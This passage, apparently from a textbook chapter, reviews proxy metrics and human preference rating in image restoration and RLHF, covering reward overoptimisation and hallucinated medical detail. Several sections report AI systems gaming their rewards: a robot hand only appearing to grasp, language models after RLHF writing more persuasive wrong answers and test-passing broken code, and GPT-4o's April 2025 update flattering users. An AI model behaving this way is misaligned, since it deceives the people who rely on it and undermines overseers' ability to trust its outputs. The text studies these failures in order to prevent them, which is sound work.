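The selection changes from B to A at λ = 400, and no positive weight selects C. The pixel term limits the output's overall difference from the target, but it does not identify the few pixels that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Here the designer would need a constraint that measures the goal more directly, such as a penalty when a text-recognition program reads a different digit in the output than in the target.

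### From ROUGE to learned preferences

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang and colleagues, reports an early large test of a reward model against an older proxy, using language models trained to summarise Reddit posts. The proxy was ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. Like pixel error, ROUGE penalises a good output that differs from the reference.

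The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model to them, and trained a language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time.

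To compare the two objectives, the researchers generated many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model. As the number of candidates grew, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, under ROUGE than under the reward models. ROUGE also agreed with raters less often as the summaries improved, on about 57% of pairs from the imitation models but only about 50% of pairs from the model trained on preferences.

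The reward model also became unreliable when the researchers weakened the penalty and optimised harder. The predicted preference kept rising, while the share of people who preferred the summaries first rose and then fell. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

### The overoptimisation curve

This rise and fall is called overoptimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model as a simulated rater to label comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the results with the gold model.

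They describe the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. In the simplest method, best-of-n, a program generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score closely follows

gold score = d · (α − β · d)

For reinforcement learning, the curve is

gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

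In both, α describes the initial benefit of optimising and β how quickly the benefit disappears. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight above.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The proxy score rises throughout, so a designer who watches only that score would not notice that the best result came at 148 answers.

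Selection partly explains why the highest proxy scores overstate true quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Among the answers with the highest proxy scores, half of the apparent advantage is then error, on average. True quality still rises with the proxy score in this case. For it to fall, the errors must become larger or more one-sided as optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the comparisons.

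In these experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for departing from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping earlier, and did not improve the gold score for the same amount of change. The problem could be worse with real raters than these curves suggest, because the proxies were trained on the gold model's own labels and the curves therefore exclude any error from differences between the gold model and people.

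Tuning directly on preference pairs does not avoid the problem. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov, Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in quality for DPO and related methods, with the decline often beginning during the first pass through the dataset. These methods have no separate reward score to watch, which may make the decline harder to notice.

### Super-resolution with a quality predictor

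Zhang and colleagues used MUSIQ in their super-resolution experiments. MUSIQ is a network trained on human judgements that scores an image without comparing it to a target. They first checked it on pairs of enlarged photographs that people had already compared. Leaving out ties, MUSIQ picked the majority's choice in 82.7% of the test pairs.

Their training data had five possible targets for each image, the original photograph and four artificially enhanced versions. In an earlier project, people had marked each enhanced version as better than, similar to or worse than the original. The previous best method trained only on versions marked better. The new method ignores these labels and uses the version of each small patch that MUSIQ scores highest. A second stage then subtracts a weighted MUSIQ score from the loss, which still includes the pixel error and the perceptual metric:

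new loss = old loss − λ · MUSIQ(x̂)

The table gives the results for one of the two networks tested. Q-Align is another quality predictor, which played no part in training.

| Training | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 22.72 dB | 0.227 | 59.5 | 3.17 |
| Versions people marked better | 22.30 dB | 0.169 | 66.4 | 3.56 |
| Patches chosen by MUSIQ | 22.08 dB | 0.167 | 68.1 | 3.67 |
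| The same, then tuned on MUSIQ | 21.77 dB | 0.174 | 70.8 | 3.75 |
| *Best-scoring target for each image* | – | – | 69.6 | 3.78 |

In a user study, people preferred the fully tuned method to the one that relied on human labels. The preferred method's PSNR was 0.53 dB lower, or about 13% more squared error, and its LPIPS distance was slightly worse. These losses were modest and in the direction expected from the perception–distortion trade-off.

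In the last two rows of the table, the network's outputs score higher on MUSIQ than the best of the images it was trained to reproduce, but not on Q-Align. The fully tuned version of the second network also exceeded the best targets on MUSIQ, by 2.0 points, and again fell short on Q-Align. Some of the gain is therefore probably specific to MUSIQ and not an improvement that people would see.

MUSIQ is also poor at detecting when enhancement has made an image worse. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,270 image groups that included at least one enhanced version people had marked as worse than the original. In 95% of these groups, MUSIQ ranked such a version above one that people considered similar to the original. The researchers chose MUSIQ because it was the best of seven predictors at detecting improvements, but it was among the worst at detecting damage. They suggest that some damage may be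 impossible to detect without seeing the original.

When they first added MUSIQ to the loss without further restrictions, the network covered its outputs with a regular pattern of artefacts that raised the score. The pixel error in the loss was not enough to prevent this. They compare the pattern to an adversarial attack, a small change to an image designed to fool a network. They avoided the artefacts by using low-rank adaptation, which permits only a restricted set of changes to the network's weights.

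### Adjusting a finished restoration

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization for Image Restoration*, leave the restoration program unchanged and improve each finished image separately. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested preference learning with feature-dependent noise.) Their method has three steps:

1. Three image generators add a little noise to the restored image and remove it again, which produces 15 variants with different fine detail.
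2. Three quality predictors, or people, pick the best and the worst of the 16 images.
3. A generator produces a new image, which the program steers towards the best one, away from the worst and back towards the first restoration.

The third step minimises

α · (preference loss) + ‖x̂ − y₀‖²

where y₀ is the first restoration. The preference loss is a Bradley–Terry loss in which closeness to the best and worst images takes the place of the score. It applies to fine detail, while the squared error applies to the coarse structure. The squared error is necessary because the variants that scored best sometimes had finer texture but had also shifted structures such as a door. But it now ties the output to the first restoration rather than to the undamaged original, which is unavailable in real use. If the first program got the structure wrong, this term helps to preserve the mistake.

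Eight image-processing experts tested the method on eight photographs. They chose among six variants of each photograph, and the program used the most and least popular variants as the best and worst. The experts then preferred the adjusted images to the first restorations in most comparisons, and to images adjusted with the automatic predictors in close to 50% of comparisons. Li and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the predictors match human preferences well, but with 64 comparisons the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The same experts made the original selections, so they were partly judging their own taste.

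The researchers do not report PSNR or any other comparison with undamaged originals, so the loss of fidelity is unknown. Their automatic scores cover 12 combinations of task and restoration program. Scores from the three predictors used to pick the variants improved in 34 of 36 cases, while scores from three other predictors improved in only 20 of 36. Scores from one of these other predictors, CLIPIQA, fell in seven of the 12 combinations. The method clearly raises the scores it selects for, but the evidence of a broader improvement is much weaker.

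### Personal photographic style

A single quality score cannot capture the preferences of two people who like different colours. The 2026 paper *Learning Personalized Photographic Style from Pairwise User Preferences* introduces a dataset of roughly 54,000 choices between different renderings of the same scene, made by 767 users who averaged about 70 comparisons each. The researchers trained three models to retouch new photographs in a user's preferred style.

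In a test, 21 participants chose the retouched image over the version the user had not preferred 70% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the starting image. They chose it over the version the user had preferred 32% to 56% of the time, so the best model's images were about as good as the ones the user had already chosen.

These results show personalisation only if the participants judged images retouched to their own taste, or if the models also beat a model with no information about the user. A model could win many comparisons by learning what most people like, because some styles in the dataset were popular in general. One professional retoucher's versions won 69% of their comparisons and another's won 34%, and reducing saturation made images less popular.

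There is no correct image here, so *Learning Personalized Photographic Style from Pairwise User Preferences* measures fidelity as how close the output is to both the preferred and the non-preferred version. With the standard training weights, the average colour difference was 4.88 from the preferred image and 5.71 from the other. Giving preferred images more weight raised these to 5.47 and 6.55. The output leaned more clearly towards the user's choice, but it was further from both images. PSNR against the preferred image fell from 36.7 to 32.7 dB.

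*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) combines five existing image scores, such as aesthetic quality and match with the prompt, and uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each user gives each score. The weighted combination predicted new choices better than any single score did. Estimating five weights takes far fewer comparisons than training a network, but the combination cannot capture a preference that none of the five scores measures.

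### Personal images over many rounds

A user who has a specific image in mind can also guide the search directly, as in the retinal experiment. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, start when rewriting the text prompt no longer helps. Their program, MultiBO, shows four variants of an image in each of 50 rounds, and the user picks those closest to the intended picture. For a single pick, the choice model extends the Bradley–Terry model to K options:

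P(pick w) = exp(f(w)) / Σ exp(f(j))

The program uses a Gaussian process to estimate f, the user's satisfaction. A choice among four options reveals more per round than a choice between two. After 50 rounds, the average LPIPS distance from the target was 0.55 with four options and 0.68 with pairs. With ten options it was 0.64, hardly better than with pairs, perhaps because users found it hard to compare so many images.

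For the evaluation, a person picked a target image that the program did not see. Thirty volunteers then compared the final images from several methods with the target and chose the two closest.

| What guided the search | Volunteers' win rate | LPIPS distance from target | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's choices | 70.8% | 0.550 | 6.67 |
| LPIPS, with access to the target | 31.8% | 0.592 | 6.17 |
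| An aesthetic score | 11.3% | 0.642 | 7.23 |

Human guidance improved both preference and fidelity, so the two do not always conflict. They coincided here because the user's goal was to match a particular image.

The comparison with LPIPS is less conclusive than it looks, because the result reflects the program's search as well as the quality of the metric. The program's search ended with a higher LPIPS distance than the person's search over the same set of images, so it must have failed to find the best images by that metric.

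Two other methods in the experiment clearly overoptimised the aesthetic score. They reached about 7.7, but Rajagopalan and colleagues describe their images as very poor. Their images averaged −0.98 and −1.23 on ImageReward, another score learned from human preferences, compared with 0.89 for the images that a person had guided.

### The learned score as a new proxy

Once a designer trains a system to maximise a preference score, the score is a proxy objective like any other, and training applies it to outputs unlike those raters compared.

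In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of image generation, Yan and Cheng (2026) distinguish the human–proxy gap from human–proxy disagreement. The gap is the mismatch between what people want and what the objective represents. It can exist even when a reward model predicts its training labels perfectly, for example because the labels leave out something the user cares about. Disagreement is the observable difference between a score and the relevant people's judgements of the same outputs. Yan and Cheng add that disagreement does not make a score worthless, since people also disagree with each other, but systematic disagreement can reveal what the score leaves out.

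Disagreement between the proxy and human raters can grow during training, so a designer has to measure it again on the new outputs. A score that matched raters on 80% of pairs before training may do little better than chance afterwards, as ROUGE did on the better summaries. Disagreement can also grow when the task changes. The quality predictors tested in *DEAR* (2025) were much worse at predicting which rendering style people prefer than on standard collections of distorted images.

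A second automatic score can help warn of problems, but it is a weak substitute for human judgement. Yan and Cheng point out that evaluating a system with the score that trained it, or a closely related one, gives little independent evidence that users are better off. For this reason, Q-Align was more informative than MUSIQ in the super-resolution experiments, but both were trained on human judgements of image quality and may miss some of the same flaws.

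Designers can reduce disagreement by collecting new comparisons on the system's current outputs and refitting the score. When Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead gathered all the comparisons before training, one system learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. With new comparisons, raters would see those rallies and could object to them. New comparisons would not correct the wrong digit on the medicine label, because the raters would choose it again.

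## When to trust the rater and when to trust the proxy

When people's choices depart from a proxy objective in a consistent direction, the choices alone do not show which of the two is closer to what the designer wants. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a program trained on people's comparisons to play Enduro, a racing game that awards points for passing other cars. The program learned to stay exactly level with the other cars instead. The researchers wanted this behaviour, so for them the game's score was the wrong measure, but a designer who wanted to win races would have to treat the same choices as errors.

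### The case for the rater

A rater can recognise success without being able to define it. The same post describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took one person less than an hour to give. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. It worked, but they found the resulting backflip much less elegant.

Raters also know which errors don't matter. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, describe a competition to reconstruct brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements, which would make scans shorter. The organisers picked the finalists by SSIM, and six radiologists then ranked the finalists' images by how well they showed disease. One team had made the air around the head almost perfectly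 black, whereas the reference images contained noise there. This lowered the team's SSIM by about 0.3, to between 0.4 and 0.5, although doctors don't use that part of the image for diagnosis. In the previous year's competition, another team had used a separate network to put the background noise back into its images, which can raise the score without helping a doctor.

### The case for the proxy

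Pixel error does not depend on whether an image looks natural, so a program cannot lower it just by making a wrong image more convincing. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) shows why this matters by comparing three losses for training networks to translate one type of brain scan into another. The experiments varied the share of training targets with tumours from 0% to 100%. Two of the losses used a discriminator, which pushes outputs to resemble the target images as a group, and the third was plain pixel error.

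All the networks then translated the same 300 new scans. With CycleGAN, one of the discriminator methods, the share of translated scans that showed a tumour rose with the share of tumours in the training targets. Depending on its training data, the network added tumours to healthy brains or removed them from sick ones. The results changed least when the training objective was pixel error, though a network trained that way also failed on tumours if its training data contained none.

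The test was hardest on CycleGAN, because it learned from unpaired scans whose mix of healthy and sick brains could differ from that of the targets. A program that was right 80% of the time judged the results in place of a doctor. Still, the experiment shows how a loss that rewards realism can change a diagnosis.

### The robot hand of 2017

In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, people compared clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The system learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the raters saw the scene from a single angle. Their choices were sensible given what the clips showed, and more comparisons of such clips would only have confirmed the mistake.

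The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge, and report that this solved the problem. The fix addressed only one trick, and the post gives no success rates before and after.

*QT-Opt* (2018), on grasping with real robots, tests whether the robot is holding an object instead of judging how the grasp looks. After each attempt, the arm moves out of view and a camera photographs the bin. The robot then tries to drop whatever it holds into the bin, and the camera takes a second picture. If the two pictures differ enough, the grasp counts as a success. Of 28 attempts recorded as failures, three were actually successful grasps, and the researchers note that the test can miss small objects. But an empty hand leaves the two pictures the same, even if the grasp looked successful.

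### Invented detail in medical images

Muckley and colleagues found false structures in reconstructed brain scans. One program drew a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Some programs made an abnormality look like normal anatomy. These images had high SSIM scores because a false vessel covers few pixels.

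The radiologists noticed such inventions, but they had the full scan for comparison. In ordinary use there would be no full scan, since the method is meant to avoid making one.

When there is no reference, raters can be a better test than a proxy, as in virtual staining. Pathologists normally dye tissue before they examine it under a microscope. In virtual staining, a network produces an image of the dyed tissue from a picture of the undyed sample. *Emerging Advances to Transform Histopathology Using Virtual Staining* calls assessment by pathologists the most comprehensive test of such images and says that MSE and SSIM cannot replace it.

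Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, tested how reliable that assessment is. Three pathologists scored virtually stained kidney images without seeing the real stain. They reached a consensus on 66 images from well-trained networks and 61 from networks whose training the researchers had stopped early. They accepted nearly all of the first group, but also some images from the second group that contained realistic but invented features.

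Such errors can affect treatment. In a case study of a lung transplant, the real stain showed many immune cells, a sign that the patient's body was rejecting the organ. One poorly trained network left out many of these cells but produced an image that otherwise looked well stained. A pathologist could have concluded that there was no rejection.

The proxies, MSE and PSNR, would not have prevented this, because their values for good and bad images overlapped heavily even when Huang and colleagues compared each image with the real stain. The team therefore built AQuA, a detector that does not need the real stain. It repeatedly translates the virtual stain back into an image of undyed tissue and forward into a stain again, and a classifier examines the whole sequence. AQuA accepted all 66 images from the well-trained networks and rejected all 61 from the other networks.

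These perfect scores need some caution. The labels record which network made an image, not whether that image contains a dangerous invention. The comparison also leaves out images on which the pathologists disagreed. After a little retraining, AQuA was 87.6% accurate on chemically stained slides from many other laboratories.

### Wrong answers that became more persuasive

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training can make a language model's errors harder to detect. It used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a short program.

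For the questions, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. One had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The other had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question. For the programs, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

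Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training. The last column below covers only tasks that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
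|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second row, people ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They did not put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

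After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas its wrong programs before training typically failed the first test.

The programming result also shows that agreement with people is a limited test of a simulated rater. The two-test reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, almost as well as two people's judgements correlated with each other (0.63), while true correctness correlated with people's judgements at only 0.49. Because people and the two-test reward both relied on simple tests, a model that learned to pass such tests could satisfy both with a broken program.

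When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded verified correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was the main cause. The study used small models by today's standards and asked people only whether an output was correct, so the size of the effect could differ considerably in other settings.

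### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

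OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs ratings is uncertain.

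The tests before release looked good. OpenAI tried the new model with a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. In such trials it tracks ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it decided to release the model because users had responded well.

Both sides of this disagreement were people. Users judged whether they liked a reply, while the testers judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended. OpenAI's written guidelines explicitly discourage flattery. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for flattery and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

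### Telling the cases apart

When raters and the proxy disagree, a designer can run several checks before deciding which one to correct.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the comparison | Guessing | A stable preference for the wrong thing |
| Vary one factor at a time | Which feature changes people's choices | Whether the designer wants that feature to count |
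| Measure success at the task | Whether the preferred output works better | Benefits and harms outside that task |
| Give raters more time or expertise | Mistakes due to haste or lack of knowledge | Errors that the material does not show |
| Compare with verified answers | How often raters approve something false | Qualities that have no correct answer |

The easiest check on a rater is to repeat items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating them in later sessions, rewording them and randomising their order. But a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could pass all three tests, even if the designer meant "emotionally supportive". To detect this, a designer can use several questions about the same quality, or ask raters what they think the word means.

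Showing the same movement from a second camera, with nothing else changed, would have revealed that the robot hand only appeared to grasp the object. For a chatbot, the designer could show raters the same advice with and without an opening compliment. If the compliment changes the raters' choice, the designer then has to decide whether it should.

Success at the task is often the most informative measure, because a cleaner image may be less useful. In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) scanned each of 44 cancer patients three times, at the standard radiation dose, about half of it and about a third. They used a neural network to remove noise from the images. The cleaned images at the lowest dose had less noise than standard-dose images produced with an older method (8.8 units against 11.2). Two radiologists then looked for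 tumours and other lesions without knowing which kind of image they were seeing. Of 233 small lesions, 79% were found by at least one radiologist in the standard-dose images produced with the older method, but only 45% in the cleaned lowest-dose images.

Some of this drop may be due to timing, because the low-dose scans were taken slightly later, when the liver stood out a little less. At the same dose, the network made no significant difference to detection. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* compares the same two methods and reports a better result for the network. Both of its readers scored tumours as more visible in the network's images, but only one found significantly more of them. The two studies disagree about whether the network helps, but even the second shows that better visibility scores do not guarantee better detection.

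Realism and usefulness also need separate tests. In *A large-scale internal validation study of unsupervised virtual trichrome staining technologies*, four pathologists tried to tell virtual stains of liver tissue from real ones at three image sizes, and failed in nine of the twelve tests. The researchers separately checked whether pathologists judged the stage of a patient's disease similarly from the virtual and real slides.

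More time and expertise help only if the necessary information is available. The pathologists who accepted invented tissue were fully qualified, but they had no real stain to compare it with. The robot hand's raters could not have found the missing information by watching the clip for longer. Wen and colleagues' second reward model was trained on judgements from evaluators with no time limit, yet training against it still made wrong answers more persuasive. Errors in the reward model may have contributed, so this is not a clean test of extra time. They also did not vary the time limit for the people who judged the final outputs, though they suggest studying more and less capable evaluators.

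Verified answers are the most direct check where they exist. A designer who does not have them for the whole dataset can still include some questions with known answers and track how often raters approve a wrong one. The designer has to measure that rate again after training, since it rose by 18 to 24 percentage points in the study by Wen and colleagues.

### Training raters to fit the choice model

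Designers can also change how they collect comparisons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests whether people can learn to choose the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The researchers tried to bring some participants' choices closer to the partial-return model, which assumes people prefer the path with the higher total reward, and others' closer to the regret model, which assumes people prefer the path with the better decisions.

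| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the calculated value beside each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people the model, then use the same task | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people the model, then use a new task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

The first method works only in experiments, because a designer who could calculate the value would not need raters. Teaching is practical, but the regret model was tiring to learn, and participants reported more trouble concentrating on the new task. The new questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They took no extra effort to use, but had small effects. In a version of the task with random events, a question meant to encourage one choice model significantly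 shifted choices towards another.

Closer agreement with the assumed model did not always improve the learned reward. People who learned the partial-return model followed it well on the same task, yet the rewards fitted to their choices led to relatively poor behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the model, which cannot always identify the right reward. The learned rewards improved in most other conditions, but the groups were small and the researchers judged the improvement from graphs without a statistical test.

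### Separate criteria and ties

Asking raters about separate criteria can explain a choice, but there is less evidence that it prevents errors. In the 2020 brain-scan competition, radiologists also scored artefacts, sharpness and contrast. At fourfold acceleration, they ranked one runner-up above the other even though it had more artefacts and a lower SSIM. Its images were sharper, which may be why they preferred it, but all these differences were small.

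The list of criteria can also influence the overall judgement. According to *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020), the organisers of the 2019 contest included separate criteria partly to suggest to radiologists what to base their ranking on. In the staining study, the pathologists scored cell nuclei, cytoplasm and the space between cells separately, but none of these scores measured whether the cells were really there, and the pathologists still accepted invented details that looked realistic.

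Allowing ties stops people from having to invent a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the distribution of answers dramatically. A reward model can learn from a tie by treating it as half a choice for each option:

loss = −½ · ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − ½ · ln σ(r(B) − r(A))

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1, so each tie pulls the two scores together. That is right if the rater finds the options equally good, but not if the rater can't tell which is better. Someone who cannot see whether a restored label should read 3 or 8 would rate both versions the same. It is safer to offer two buttons, "equally good" and "can't tell", and to leave "can't tell" answers out of training. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also excludes these answers, but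 does not test whether this helps. The evidence that ties improve the final system comes mostly from simulated raters.

### Targeted questions

A learner can also focus its questions on what earlier data left unclear. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a robot that has watched a person demonstrate a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee. The person may have kept the cup away from a laptop but paid little attention to its distance from people. The robot detects which features the demonstrations covered poorly and discards its conclusions about them. It then shows the rater pairs of movements that differ in those features and says which feature to focus on.

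The choice model gives each feature l an attention value β:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ βₗ · wₗ · (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)))

Here w is how much the person cares about a feature, and φ is how strongly the feature is present in a movement. If β is zero, the learner assumes that the rater ignored the feature.

In simulations, the corrected starting point improved the learned reward over a standard method by an average of 13% after five questions and 11% after ten. Twelve people then tried both the corrected starting point and the explanations. Each significantly improved the learned reward, and the two worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the perceived workload. These conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers specified which features the demonstrations had covered poorly instead of having the program detect them, and told participants what the robot's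 goals should be.

The method can fail if raters do not follow the instruction. Suppose a rater gives distance from people a weight of 2 and distance from the laptop a weight of 1.5. Movement A is one unit better for people and one unit worse for the laptop. If the rater considers only people, the model predicts that they will choose A 88% of the time. If the rater weighs both, the score difference is 0.5 and they choose A only 62% of the time. A learner that assumes the rater considers only people would then estimate the weight on people as 0.5 instead of 2.

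### AI help for raters

AI systems can help raters by breaking a task into parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer or arguing for opposite sides. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help did not test it on subtle, misleading errors. They name one exception, a 2022 study of AI-written criticism by Saunders and colleagues. Subtle, misleading errors matter most here because raters can find obvious ones by themselves.

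Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. A method that detects flaws that were trained in on purpose may therefore miss errors that arise by accident in ordinary training.

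AQuA is more encouraging, since it caught inventions that pathologists had accepted. But Huang and colleagues compared it with pathologists working alone, without giving it to them as an aid. Pathologists using AQuA might overrule a correct warning, or trust it too much and check less carefully. Only a study of people using it could show whether the combination makes fewer mistakes.

### Does instruction discard what raters know?

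One objection to training or instructing raters is that the designer wanted their judgement because the proxy was incomplete. The objection holds if the instruction amounts to "choose the image with the lower pixel error", because a program can calculate that more cheaply and accurately, so the comparisons would add nothing.

This objection is weaker against instructions about how to express a preference. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" lets the rater decide what a good decision is. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* argues that its methods change how people turn their values into choices but not the values themselves. Its experiments cannot confirm this, because the researchers taught every participant the reward function in advance, so participants had no values of their own at stake and no knowledge that the researchers lacked. A stronger test would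 recruit people with relevant experience, such as pharmacists who know which labels patients misread, and check whether that knowledge still affects their choices after training.

The results from Merker and colleagues give the objection some support. One participant liked balancing the features personally, and another was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. In simulations with one poorly covered feature, the explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse with further questions. The answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the rater's focus as the robot learns, but leave this to later work.

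Different questions can also provide different information. In the lottery example from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asking about outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, while asking about decisions shows that buying a ticket is a bad idea. A designer can ask both questions and leave a random share of the comparisons without any instruction. If raters with and without the instruction consistently disagree about the same pairs, the designer should check those pairs against the task itself or a verified answer.
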